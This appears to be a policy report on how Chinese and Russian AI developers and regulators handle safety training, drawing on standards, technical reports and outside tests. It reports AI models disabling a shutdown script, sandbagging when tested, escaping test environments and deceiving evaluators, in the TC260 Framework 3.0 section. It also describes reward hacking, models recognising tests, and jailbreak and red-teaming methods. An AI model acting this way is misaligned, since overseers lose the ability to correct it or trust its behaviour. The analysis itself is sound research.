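# Safety training in Chinese and Russian frontier AI programmes: what the public record shows

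## What safety training is and which programmes are in question

Safety training is the part of AI development meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and behave as its overseers intend. It happens inside the company, mostly after the model has acquired its basic abilities, and outsiders can inspect little of it. Whether Chinese and Russian developers do it, and how thoroughly, now matters in practice because companies around the world run Chinese models and because arguments about an AI arms race often rest on a guess about the answer. A developer can address safety at no fewer than five points in a model or the service built on it, and may be careful at one and careless at another, so the usual yes-or-no guess is too simple.

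### From raw text to a finished service

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. In pre-training, a computer adjusts these numbers until the model is good at predicting the next fragment of text across a huge body of writing. The resulting model contains a great deal of information but doesn't consistently refuse any kind of request. If a user asks it for help shutting down a regional power grid by breaking into the control systems, it processes the request as the opening of a document and writes a plausible continuation, which might be a news story, a forum argument or a set of instructions.

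The developer can filter the training text before this stage, for instance by removing working attack code for industrial controllers. The model can then give less help with the grid request. Filtering has limits, though, because engineering textbooks and defenders' reports also explain how grids fail, and a model with web search can look up what its developer removed.

Post-training is all the training that follows pre-training. It is used for safety, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the International AI Safety Report that capability gains increasingly come from this phase too. It usually starts with example answers. Staff or another model write a desired reply to the grid request, perhaps a refusal with an offer to explain how operators protect substations, and training makes similar replies more likely. The trained model tends to respond the same way to close paraphrases,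 but does so less reliably when the user splits the attack into ten ordinary-looking technical questions.

Next, the model writes two answers and a human, or an AI system working from written principles, picks the better one. Developers commonly use these ratings to train a second model to score each answer, assuming that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If a refusal scores 2 and a set of instructions scores 0, the formula predicts that raters choose the refusal about 88 percent of the time. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Ratings work well for borderline cases, such as when a grid engineer asks about relay failures for a legitimate reason and should get help.

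In training with rewards, the model works through many tasks with a checkable result, such as code that must pass a test, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward. A developer can include the grid attack among the tasks and reward the model for declining. If the exercises reward only getting into the target machine, the model learns the persistence an attacker would want, and the refusals it learned earlier may never be triggered, because nobody in the exercise mentions an attack. A similar gap appears in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) of a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 refused most cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose, but none of the ten tasks that required it to build exploits (code that turns a software flaw into a way in). CAISI did not trace the cause,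 but the pattern is what one would expect if the model's refusals depended on how a request was worded.

Service-layer guardrails are filters that run on the developer's servers, separately from the model. A smaller program checks the user's request and can block it, or checks the answer while it is being generated and can cut it off. The user sees a refusal even if the model itself would have complied, so a test through a company's website measures the model and filter together. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and warned that Z.ai's own service might behave differently. It tested the safeguards of the American models with their developers' filters switched on. That is a fair comparison for someone choosing between a download and a subscription, but a poor guide to which company did more safety training.

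### Three aims and one word

The same training methods can serve different purposes. Content control makes a model avoid or slant topics that the state restricts. Misuse safeguards stop it from helping with harmful requests, such as planning an attack on a power grid. Training against loss of control addresses harm that nobody asked for. For example, a grid operator might use the model as a maintenance agent, and the model might disable a monitoring system because it keeps interrupting the task.

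Success at one of these is no evidence of success at another, because the training material differs. A developer can write ten thousand example refusals about political leaders without including one about attacks on electrical substations. The resulting model may decline a question about 1989 and then help plan such an attack. A model that handles both requests properly may still switch off the systems that monitor it, because training it to refuse requests doesn't help when nobody has made one. Results can also differ between types of misuse. Despite its refusals of malicious cyber requests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models that CAISI tested. Content control does show that a developer has the staff and methods to change what its model will say. If that model helps with weapons, it is more likely that the developer didn't make preventing this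 a priority than that it was unable to.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety and security, as does the Russian *bezopasnost*. A Chinese document on "AI anquan" may therefore deal with data leaks, banned political content, cyberattacks or runaway systems, and a translator has to pick one English word for all of them. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) write in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, that the term has more often meant public safety and social stability in China. Their contacts close to the regulators described the working definition as security and information control. Biological, chemical and similar misuse received little attention by comparison. Loss of control was largely absent from the priorities of the leading developers, who generally treated safety as a matter of compliance.

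That account rests on conversations with unnamed people, and Triolo came away from the same conference with a different impression. In his part of the collection, he describes a maturing network of research institutes that work on testing AI agents and on catastrophic risks, and he thinks the narrow meaning of *anquan* is beginning to change. Both observations can be right, because most of the institutes do not train the models that the public uses.

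### Open weights and distillation

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone may download, use and modify without going through the developer's app or programming interface. Chinese open-weight models are widely used. In September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen became the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them.

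When a developer releases a model's weights, the service-layer guardrails stay on the developer's servers. The download includes only the refusals that post-training built into the weights, and further training can weaken them. If the person with the grid request can retrain the model, he no longer needs to find a prompt that gets past its refusals.

Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, can also affect how safely a model behaves. If a developer collects a stronger model's answers to programming and network problems, the student model can gain skills useful for an attack without seeing the teacher refuse a request. If the collection includes refusals, the student may copy those too, and outsiders then see safe behaviour that the developer never set out to train. American companies accuse Chinese ones of distilling their models on a large scale, so a model's behaviour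 is uncertain evidence of what its developer intended.

### The programmes and their ties to the state

The Chinese programmes in question are those of DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), MiniMax, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, StepFun and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The Russian ones are those of Sber and Yandex. Several of these organisations are state-linked, in different senses.

DeepSeek's case is the best documented, and it changed during 2026. In June its founder, Liang Wenfeng, led a funding round of 50 billion yuan. Institutional investors, including the Chinese government, supplied 30 billion of it, and Liang kept full voting control, according to a Chinese press report summarised in ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026). A second round later in the year raised nearly $16 billion. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that the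 investors included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions.

Company registration records show that the platform holding the second-round investors' money owns 17.3 percent of DeepSeek, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, and an entity under the state-backed broker Citic Securities each contributed about 7.7 percent of the round, or roughly 1.3 percent of DeepSeek apiece. China Telecom, also state-owned, invested less. These stakes are small next to Liang's voting control in June, but they may understate DeepSeek's relationship with the state. Graylin and colleagues call DeepSeek a national champion whose valuation rests partly on the expectation that the state will back it.

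The Shanghai AI Laboratory is a government-supported research institution that trains its own InternLM models and tests other developers' models. Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua, a public university, and received investment from city-government funds before selling shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. StepFun has also raised state capital from Shanghai. MiniMax, like Z.ai, trades in Hong Kong, and Moonshot is a private company in which Alibaba is a major investor. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are publicly traded companies with mostly private shareholders. ByteDance is private, though a state-backed fund owns one percent of its main Chinese subsidiary and has a seat on that subsidiary's board. In Russia, the state owns just over half of Sber, the country's largest bank, while private Russian investors bought Yandex's domestic business from its Dutch parent in 2024.

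Chinese regulators have power over every company on the list, whoever owns it, so share registers show only part of the state's influence. Graylin and colleagues found that central and local governments were seeking equity in start-ups, and that firms with plans abroad resisted because state ownership can become a liability there. The US also designates some Chinese firms as military companies, which is separate from state ownership. In June 2026 the US Defense Department added 188 Chinese entities to its list of such companies, according to ETO, and major firms denied military ties.

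These programmes' closeness to the frontier matters because the more capable a model is, the more harm it could do without safeguards. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine difficult tests into one index, and the table below is based on its October scores. The later scores come from TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) and Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4*. Stan (2026) reports in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that Alibaba decided to keep its flagship model closed.

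| Model | Developer | Score | Month (2026) | Weights at that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic (US) | 58 | October | closed |
| MiniMax M4 | MiniMax | 47 | December | closed |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 46 | October | not yet released |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | 43 | November | closed |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 32 | October | public |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 32 | October | public |

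American developers have released stronger models since October, so the gap to the leading models is now larger than the table shows. Z.ai has also released a newer model, GLM-5.4, which beat both Qwen4-Max and Kimi K3.1 Pro on one coding test, according to 凤凰网's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026).

Chinese models are some months behind the frontier. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring, and judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be level with an OpenAI model from the previous December. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) says the lag may reach up to nine months. But *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-run China Daily, reported in October that the gap had shrunk to about 3 percent, the lowest on record.

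The choice of test can produce a disagreement this large. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91 percent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 93. On a private CAISI software test, they scored 42 and 80. When Artificial Analysis replaced several tests in its index with harder and more often private ones, the lead over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. The larger gaps are probably the better guide, since nearly every strong model now does well on the older public tests.

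ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and StepFun are harder to rank. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Baidu's best model tied for first place with the leading American models on Chatbot Arena in December 2025, but that ranking depends on users' votes between pairs of answers and can be gamed. Sber and Yandex are not among the eighteen developers in the comparison charts that Artificial Analysis showed in December, but neither is ByteDance, so absence is only slight evidence that a developer's model is weak.

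### What counts as evidence

Laws and standards are the easiest evidence to obtain, but they show only what a regulator demands, not whether a company does the minimum, more, or less. A developer's technical report can describe the training itself in more detail than any other public document, but the developer chooses what to include. CAISI notes that Z.ai published coding results for GLM-5.2 but none for cyber capability or safeguards. Z.ai may not have run those tests, or may have run them without publishing the results. A safety framework is a written policy in which a company names the dangers it tests for and promises how it will respond. It becomes informative once a model reaches one of the policy's danger levels and the company has to act.

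Outside tests are the best evidence of behaviour, but each covers only one version of a model in one configuration. If a model helps with the grid attack, testers know it will do so. A refusal is weaker evidence, because the model may comply with a prompt nobody tried or may have recognised the test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous abilities can go unnoticed before release. Testers also cannot easily tell whether the developer deliberately trained the model to refuse or the model picked up the refusal through distillation.

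Job advertisements and staff lists can show that a safety team exists and what it works on, but hardly whether anyone listens to it. To learn that, outsiders depend on leaks and private conversations, which are selective and hard to check. In July 2026 the heads of Chinese AI companies told Graylin and colleagues that they felt no government pressure to stop publishing weights. The same month, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that the authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models. Graylin gives three possible explanations without choosing between them: the companies did not yet know, the government had not decided, or the planned restriction was narrower than it sounded.

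## What Chinese rules require of a model before release

China has had binding rules for public chatbots since August 2023, when the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect. Seven government bodies issued them, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates online content. Companies must pass an official review before they open a chatbot to the Chinese public, and the review covers training as well as filtering. It concentrates on whether the chatbot's answers contain prohibited content. The published tests barely address whether the model could help someone attack a power grid.

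### How a chatbot gets approved

Article 17 of the Measures requires a safety assessment and a filing for any service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". Regulators apply this phrase to practically every general-purpose chatbot, although it sounds like a description of social media.

The company begins with a self-assessment. Its staff, or a firm it hires, compile a list of banned keywords, write a few thousand test questions, put them to the model and record the results. They also document where the training data came from and what instructions they gave the people who labelled it.

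The company then files with the internet regulator's office in its province. The file normally includes the self-assessment report, the user agreement, the labelling rules, the keyword list and the test questions. Officials also get access to the model to ask their own questions. If the provincial office is satisfied, it sends the file to Beijing, where the Cyberspace Administration makes the final decision and adds approved services to a public list. The list had 302 entries at the end of 2024. A company that builds its app on another company's approved model needs only a simpler registration with the local office.

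The filing works like a licence rather than a notification. Baidu opened its Ernie chatbot to the general public only at the end of August 2023, when the first approvals were granted. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and others with batches of questions, many of them about politically sensitive topics and Xi Jinping. Someone at a Hangzhou company told the newspaper that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons, and that passing took months of guessing and adjusting.

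After launch, Article 14 requires a company that discovers its chatbot is producing illegal content to stop it, correct the problem by measures such as further training, and report it. Article 19 lets officials inspect the service and requires the company to explain the sources, scale and types of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work. Chinese regulators can therefore demand much more information about a model's training than any outside tester can, but they publish almost nothing of what they learn.

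### Who is exempt

Article 2 limits the Measures to services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public are exempt. The exemption covers a model that a developer keeps for its own engineers or sells only abroad. The Measures contain no special exemption for the military, but a model that the armed forces use internally is outside their scope because it doesn't serve the public.

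Separate measures from 2023 require an ethics committee to review some AI research projects, including certain highly autonomous decision systems. According to Xinhua's report *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026), the industry ministry is now organising several cities to carry out such reviews. This review is a much lighter check than the filing, and the committee usually belongs to the institution whose work it reviews.

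The exemption makes sense if the danger is that a chatbot will spread prohibited content, because a model without public users can't do that. It makes much less sense if the danger is losing control of the model. A developer could run a powerful model as an agent on its own servers for months and give it access to the company's code and training systems. It would not have to file anything until it offered the model to the public.

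The Measures don't mention open weights. The national standard that fills in the technical detail defines a provider as someone who offers generation services through an interactive or programmable interface. Under that wording, publishing weights for download is not a service. Most leading Chinese developers also run a chatbot in China, so some version of their model is reviewed. But the approval covers the chatbot with its filters, and the download doesn't include those filters.

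### What the national standard tests

The detailed requirements are in SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a standard for generative AI services from China's market regulator and its standards administration, which took effect on 1 November 2025. TC260, the committee that writes China's national cybersecurity and AI safety standards, drafted it with research institutes and companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and MiniMax. The "GB/T" in its number, GB/T 45654, marks it as a recommended standard, so it is formally advisory. But its introduction lists filing, testing and evaluation as its uses, and a company that ignored it would struggle to show a regulator that its chatbot was safe.

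An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "socialist core values" (eight risks), discrimination (nine), commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement (five), violations of other people's rights, including privacy and reputation (seven), and inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine (two). A second appendix describes how to test for these risks. The developer needs at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and at least 2,000 questions for testing the model's answers. It also needs 500 questions the model should refuse and 500 it should answer, and it updates all the questions monthly.

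| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Required result | How a developer can meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | not specified | at most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content | choosing other sources |
| Training data after filtering | 4,000 items by hand, 10% of the data by software | 96% clean by hand, 98% by software | filtering the data |
| The model's unprocessed answers | 1,000 questions by hand, 1,000 by software | 90% clean | changing the model |
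| Questions to refuse | 300 | at least 95% refused | training or a filter |
| Questions to answer | 300 | at most 5% refused | training or a fairly precise filter |

The 90 percent requirement is in the standard's main text, while the refusal rates appear only in the second appendix, which is labelled "for reference".

Suppose a chatbot relies on a keyword filter for its refusals. An assessor draws 300 questions that the chatbot should refuse, and it refuses 288 (96 percent). It passes this part because the minimum is 285. The assessor then draws 300 questions that it should answer, and the filter blocks 21 (7 percent), which is more than the maximum of 15. The chatbot therefore fails, because the assessor can judge its output safety compliant only if it meets every requirement.

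The developer now removes some keywords. The chatbot wrongly refuses only 12 ordinary questions, which is acceptable, but it now catches just 282 of the questions it should refuse, so it fails again. The questions it should answer are deliberately chosen to cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so many of them use the same words as the questions it should refuse. To pass both parts, the developer needs a way to tell a school history question from a provocation. It could run a trained classifier beside the model or train the model itself to make the distinction.

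The chatbot could also pass by luck. If it refuses exactly 95 percent of such questions in the long run, it will refuse at least 285 out of 300 a little more than half the time. A developer that tests its own chatbot can draw another sample if the first one fails.

### Training or filtering

The requirement for 90 percent clean answers affects training most directly, because the standard defines a model's answer as its original output before any other processing. Filtering out bad answers before they reach the user therefore doesn't help a model pass. If the raw model falls short, the developer has to change it, and the standard suggests additional training on safety examples and retesting against the question bank. A model that already gives enough clean answers needs no change, so one that learned to give them by distillation from another company's model could also pass.

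Other clauses require developers to treat the safety of the model's answers as one of the main measures of quality during training. Developers must also check the model regularly for backdoors (hidden triggers that make it misbehave) and reassess it after important updates. The person who labels a training example can't also review it, and a reviewer must approve every example intended to make the model safer. For examples that teach ordinary skills, checking a sample from each batch by hand is enough. The labelling instructions "should" cover all 31 risks, but that item is optional in the assessment.

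A keyword filter can meet much of the remaining requirements. Providers must monitor what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter illegal or "unhealthy" material, which server software can do. Keyword filtering is also an accepted way to clean training data, but the data must then pass a human check.

Two companion standards, both recommended rather than mandatory, cover data and labelling in more depth. The government issued final versions in April 2025, but by that November Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translates Chinese policy documents, had found no public full text of either. The draft on training data, SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), gives some idea of what the final version may contain. Under the draft, a developer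 would have to record the web address or supplier of its data, search the data for 29 kinds of risky content, and filter out what it found.

One clause in the draft would require a developer that fine-tunes its model on text from another AI system, a form of distillation, to record which version of that system produced the text and when. If the final standard kept the clause and companies follow it, the records could help settle whether a Chinese model learned its refusals from an American one. The companies would keep these records, which Chinese regulators, but not American ones, could request.

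### How much of the standard is political

Three of the 31 risks are clearly political: inciting subversion of the state, harming the national interest or image, and inciting separatism or social instability. The other five under "socialist core values" are terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false information, and anything else the law prohibits. Regulators can use several of these against political speech, but they overlap with what companies elsewhere block.

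The standard's 31 risks do not explicitly include weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. An assessor could stretch the entries on terrorism, danger to someone's health or other illegal content to cover some cases. The standard also requires protection of the model against tampering, data theft and malicious prompts, but this requirement does not cover attackers who use the model against other targets, such as a power grid.

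The standard requires at least 50 test questions for each risk in the first two groups, socialist values and discrimination, and at least 20 for each of the others. The minimum total is 1,130 questions, with 400 for socialist values, 450 for discrimination and 280 for everything else. The three plainly political risks account for 150 of these, or 13 percent. The keyword list gives more weight to politics, with at least 1,600 entries for socialist values and 900 for discrimination. "Political censorship" is therefore too narrow a description of what the standard tests, but the many questions about discrimination don't make it a test for dangerous capabilities.

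The question bank must contain 2,000 questions, 870 of which the developer is free to allot. It could use some of these to test for help with attacks on infrastructure. If it wrote 20 such questions and the model answered all of them with working instructions, about 10 would turn up in a random sample of 1,000, lowering the score by one percentage point. A model can therefore pass with 90 percent even if it fails every question on infrastructure attacks, the subject that matters most.

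The same arithmetic applies to political questions. If the bank contains 2,000 questions and 150 of them cover the three political risks, a model could get all 150 wrong and still score 92.5 percent. The Cyberspace Administration would be very unlikely to approve such a model. The main test for political content is presumably the officials' own questioning, and the published thresholds are a poor guide to how strict that is.

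### What is known about enforcement

The Measures are binding. Article 21 applies the penalties in existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service. They have used these powers. In 2024 a district office in Chongqing formally warned a company for offering access to ChatGPT without a safety assessment. The Cyberspace Administration said it dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 pieces of illegal content during the first stage of a 2025 national campaign against AI misuse.

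Those figures show that regulators are monitoring the market. They are much weaker evidence about the leading developers, since most of the products were small apps and services, and typical offences were selling face-swapping tools or operating without a filing. The regulator publishes the names of services it approves, but not its test questions, the scores or the applications it rejected. Outsiders therefore can't tell by what margin a model from DeepSeek or Moonshot passed, or how many attempts it took.

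CSET, which translated SAMR and SAC's standard for generative AI services, doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly. In September 2026, three years after the Measures took effect, Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre, said China urgently needed to add routine professional testing of guardrails, contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by China's national radio, CNR. Wang's remarks suggest that officials check a model's resistance to manipulation much less regularly than the standard's monthly updates and repeat assessments would imply.

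### What has changed since

TC260 has set up a working group for AI safety standards, which can draft tests but can't punish companies that fail them. The committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of risks and countermeasures, has changed more visibly, with revisions every September. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, published in the newsletter Geopolitechs, describes these updates as a way for the Cyberspace Administration to keep its influence over AI policy.

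TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) warned that AI could make it far easier for non-experts to design and obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The second version, from September 2025, refined the classes of risk and added principles for grading them, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by SESEC, a European standards office in China.

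TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) covers loss of control in considerably more depth. It lists insufficient safety alignment during training as a separate risk and describes models that acquire permissions without authorisation, deceive evaluators and hide their capabilities. It recounts industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately did worse when they noticed a test, and broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. It also warns that agents may launch cyberattacks on their own initiative while pursuing a legitimate task. The framework acknowledges that users can remove the safety mechanisms from open-weight models and that the developer can't then repair every copy.

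Chinese authorities have now raised these problems, but the framework is advisory. In *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview on state television, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called it a guide without compulsory force that regulators can still use as a yardstick when supervising companies. Another expert told CNR that the assessment system combines companies' self-assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Companies have also made voluntary safety commitments, and CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry, tests models, but neither is a condition of approval.

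A law could change this. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at China's planning agency, said that the government would speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. China then still had no dedicated national AI law, according to the business magazine Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) adds that developers and operators would have to strengthen their risk management and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try things out under supervision, would ease the burden.

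The statement is a non-binding plan, and it isn't new. The State Council put an AI law on its legislative agenda in 2023 and again in 2024. The justice minister promised in March 2026 to speed up research on AI legislation, and the planning agency had already announced a faster timetable in July, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. Still, the phrase "whole life cycle" could matter. If the law covers development as well as public services, it could close the gap for models that a company uses only internally. It will change little for frontier safety if it only combines the existing rules for public services into one statute.

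### Censorship, or a foundation for something else

Critics see the whole system as censorship described in technical terms, and they have good evidence. The lead agency is an internet censor, the first risks on the list are subversion and harm to the national image, and the best-known accounts of official testing are about political questions. In its introduction to SAMR and SAC's draft on training data, CSET notes that the draft's idea of safety includes suppressing criticism of Communist Party rule. The exemptions also fit this reading, since they cover exactly the models that can't influence the public.

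Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) that each new rule gives Chinese regulators expertise and tools, such as the algorithm registry, that they can reuse for the next one. The standard for generative AI services supports that argument. Any developer that takes it seriously has people who write adversarial questions and review safety examples, retests its models after updates, and has a regulator who may ask to see the records. If the government wanted models to refuse help with grid attacks, it could add a 32nd risk to the standard's appendix, and most of the necessary staff, procedures and oversight would already exist.

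Both descriptions are accurate, and the disagreement is about how much of this system would carry over. Much of it would work for misuse safeguards, because the training methods are the same. The pass mark would have to change, because a 10 percent failure rate may be tolerable for rude or biased answers but is far too high for questions about nerve agents. Regulators would also need specialists who can tell whether an answer would help an attacker or only sounds as if it would.

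Much less would carry over to tests for loss of control. Testers currently ask a model questions and inspect its written responses. An agent may disable its own monitoring without writing anything objectionable, so testers have to give it tools and a long task, then examine what it did. Version 3.0 of the framework has an appendix on managing the risks of agents, but the approval process has no equivalent test with a pass mark.

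Developers may also address risks outside the list without being ordered to. GLM-5.2's refusals of malicious cyber requests may be an example, since cyberattacks are not among the 31 risks. But Chinese rules don't require Z.ai to tell the public whether it trained the model to refuse such requests.

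## What Chinese developers publish about how they train for safety

Some Chinese developers describe their safety training voluntarily. The fullest accounts of training models to refuse harmful requests come from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. All three accounts date from 2025 and describe much the same methods that American companies use. DeepSeek's reports on its newer models contain less about refusals. Several developers now also write about agents that cheat on their training tasks.

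### DeepSeek's R1 paper

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model that made it internationally known, with a paper that covered safety in a few sentences. In September, *Nature* published a revised version of the paper. The reviewers had asked for more information about safety, and the supplement includes a detailed safety report.

DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with model-written answers and labelled each answer safe or unsafe under its own guidelines. It then used the labels to train a second model to score new answers. In the more common pairwise method, raters must choose the better of two answers even if both are unsafe. Labelling each answer separately allowed DeepSeek to mark both as unsafe.

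DeepSeek used scores for safety and helpfulness only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps (updates to the model) in R1's final training stage. It had found that longer training on such scores can lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developer wanted. For example, if answers that open with a warning score higher, a model might learn to add a warning and then give working instructions for something harmful. DeepSeek limited the helpfulness score in the same way, so the short period of safety scoring is poor evidence that it cared little about safety.

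DeepSeek tested R1 on public benchmarks and on more than a thousand questions of its own, in Chinese and English. It rated the model without its safety filter as moderately safe, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, raised the share of unsafe answers from about 25 percent to about 86 percent. On DeepSeek's own service, a keyword list flags risky conversations and another DeepSeek model reviews them. With that filter running, about 4 percent of answers to jailbreaks were unsafe.

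Most of R1's resistance to jailbreaks thus comes from a service-layer guardrail, which the downloadable weights lack. DeepSeek acknowledges this and advises companies that run open models to add similar controls. The rest of the report is more credible because DeepSeek published such unflattering figures. But the tests measured whether R1's answers were harmful, not how much R1 could help someone build a weapon. The report also describes no training against loss of control.

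R1 may have learned some of its refusals from the output of OpenAI's models rather than from DeepSeek's own safety training. In a disclosure reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek acknowledged that some web pages in its training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. It said it hadn't deliberately added such text in the last phase of pre-training.

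### What changed with V4

R1's safety report is probably a poor guide to DeepSeek's current models. The table of contents of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has no entry on safety, and the chapter on post-training describes no training on refusals. DeepSeek also stopped using the kind of separate scoring model that supplied R1's safety score. For tasks without a checkable answer, V4 itself now grades answers against written criteria. Those criteria could include safety, but DeepSeek's examples of training goals are mathematics, coding, agent work and following instructions.

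How DeepSeek assembles its final model could also affect the model's refusals. DeepSeek trains more than ten specialist models and then trains one model to imitate them all. For each specialist, this imitation training reduces D = Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/q(y)], where p(y) is the probability that the final model gives answer y and q(y) is the probability that the specialist gives it. D is zero when the two models behave identically.

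Suppose the final model refuses 60 percent of requests to write an exploit, while the coding specialist refuses 5 percent. If a model can only refuse or comply, D is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.95), or about 1.1. Training lowers D by making the final model refuse less often, until it refuses as rarely as the specialist. A specialist that refused reliably would make the final model refuse more often, so the effect on refusals depends on what the specialists learned. DeepSeek's list of specialists is incomplete, and an unlisted one could be for safety.

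*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on a smaller model released in September, has no safety heading either. DeepSeek writes that it kept V4's training recipe and changed the data. Both models must still have had some training or filtering for prohibited content to pass the official review, so its absence from the reports is better evidence of what DeepSeek wants to tell other engineers than of what it does.

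### Alibaba's safety classifier

Alibaba has published its most detailed safety work separately from its reports on the main Qwen models. Qwen3Guard, released in September 2025, is a family of small open-weight models that classify prompts and answers as safe, unsafe or controversial. One version judges a complete text, and another checks an answer word by word as a chatbot writes it.

The "controversial" label is for material that one company might allow and another might block. To find such material, Alibaba trained strict and lenient versions of the classifier and looked for texts on which they disagreed. A company that uses Qwen3Guard can decide whether to treat material with this label as safe or unsafe.

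The categories in Alibaba's classifier include violence and weapons, non-violent crimes such as hacking, sexual content, self-harm, private data, copyright and "politically sensitive topics". Alibaba defines the political category as deliberate falsehoods about governments, historical events or public figures. Developers can therefore use the same classifier both to control content and to guard against misuse. None of the categories covers an agent that disables its own monitoring.

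Alibaba also used the classifier to train Qwen3-4B, a small model with four billion parameters. The model answered test prompts and received a large penalty for unsafe answers, a smaller penalty for refusals, and a helpfulness score as its reward for everything else. An explanation of how operators protect substations therefore scores higher than a flat refusal of the grid request, and the attack instructions score lowest.

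| Qwen3-4B, without extended reasoning | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, judged by a larger Qwen model | 47.5% | 86.5% |
| Safe answers, judged by an outside classifier | 64.7% | 98.1% |
| Refusals, judged by the same outside classifier | 12.9% | 5.3% |

The model became safer and refused less, which counters the common worry that safety training makes models useless. But the two judges' ratings differ considerably, so the exact rates mean little. Before this training, Qwen3-4B had already been through Alibaba's ordinary post-training, yet the larger Qwen model still rated more than half its answers to these difficult prompts unsafe. Alibaba hasn't shown that it trained its flagship models with the new method, so Qwen3Guard is mainly evidence that it can train models this way.

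### Moonshot's attacker and Z.ai's scores

Moonshot's July 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes an automated way to generate safety training data. Staff wrote starting prompts about violence, fraud, discrimination and other common risks. An attacking model repeatedly rewrote them as role play, fiction or academic discussion, the target model answered, and a judge model decided whether each attack had worked. The attacking model can produce far more disguised versions of these prompts than staff could write by hand, but it starts from the harms they thought of.

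Moonshot then tested K2 with Promptfoo, an open-source attack tool. In the criminal category, which includes cybercrime and chemical and biological weapons, K2 resisted practically all direct requests but only 56 percent of conversations that began innocently and escalated step by step. Moonshot wrote only three prompts for each pairing of a harm with an attack technique, or six when it tested both English and Chinese. A model that resists half of such attacks on average would still resist all three one time in eight, so K2's results for individual harms are very uncertain.

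Z.ai's report on GLM-4.5, also from 2025, is much less detailed. It gives a score of about 90 percent on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as ethics, illegal activities and mental health. This is one of the weaker kinds of safety evidence, because a model can choose the safe answer from a list and still write attack instructions when a user asks for them.

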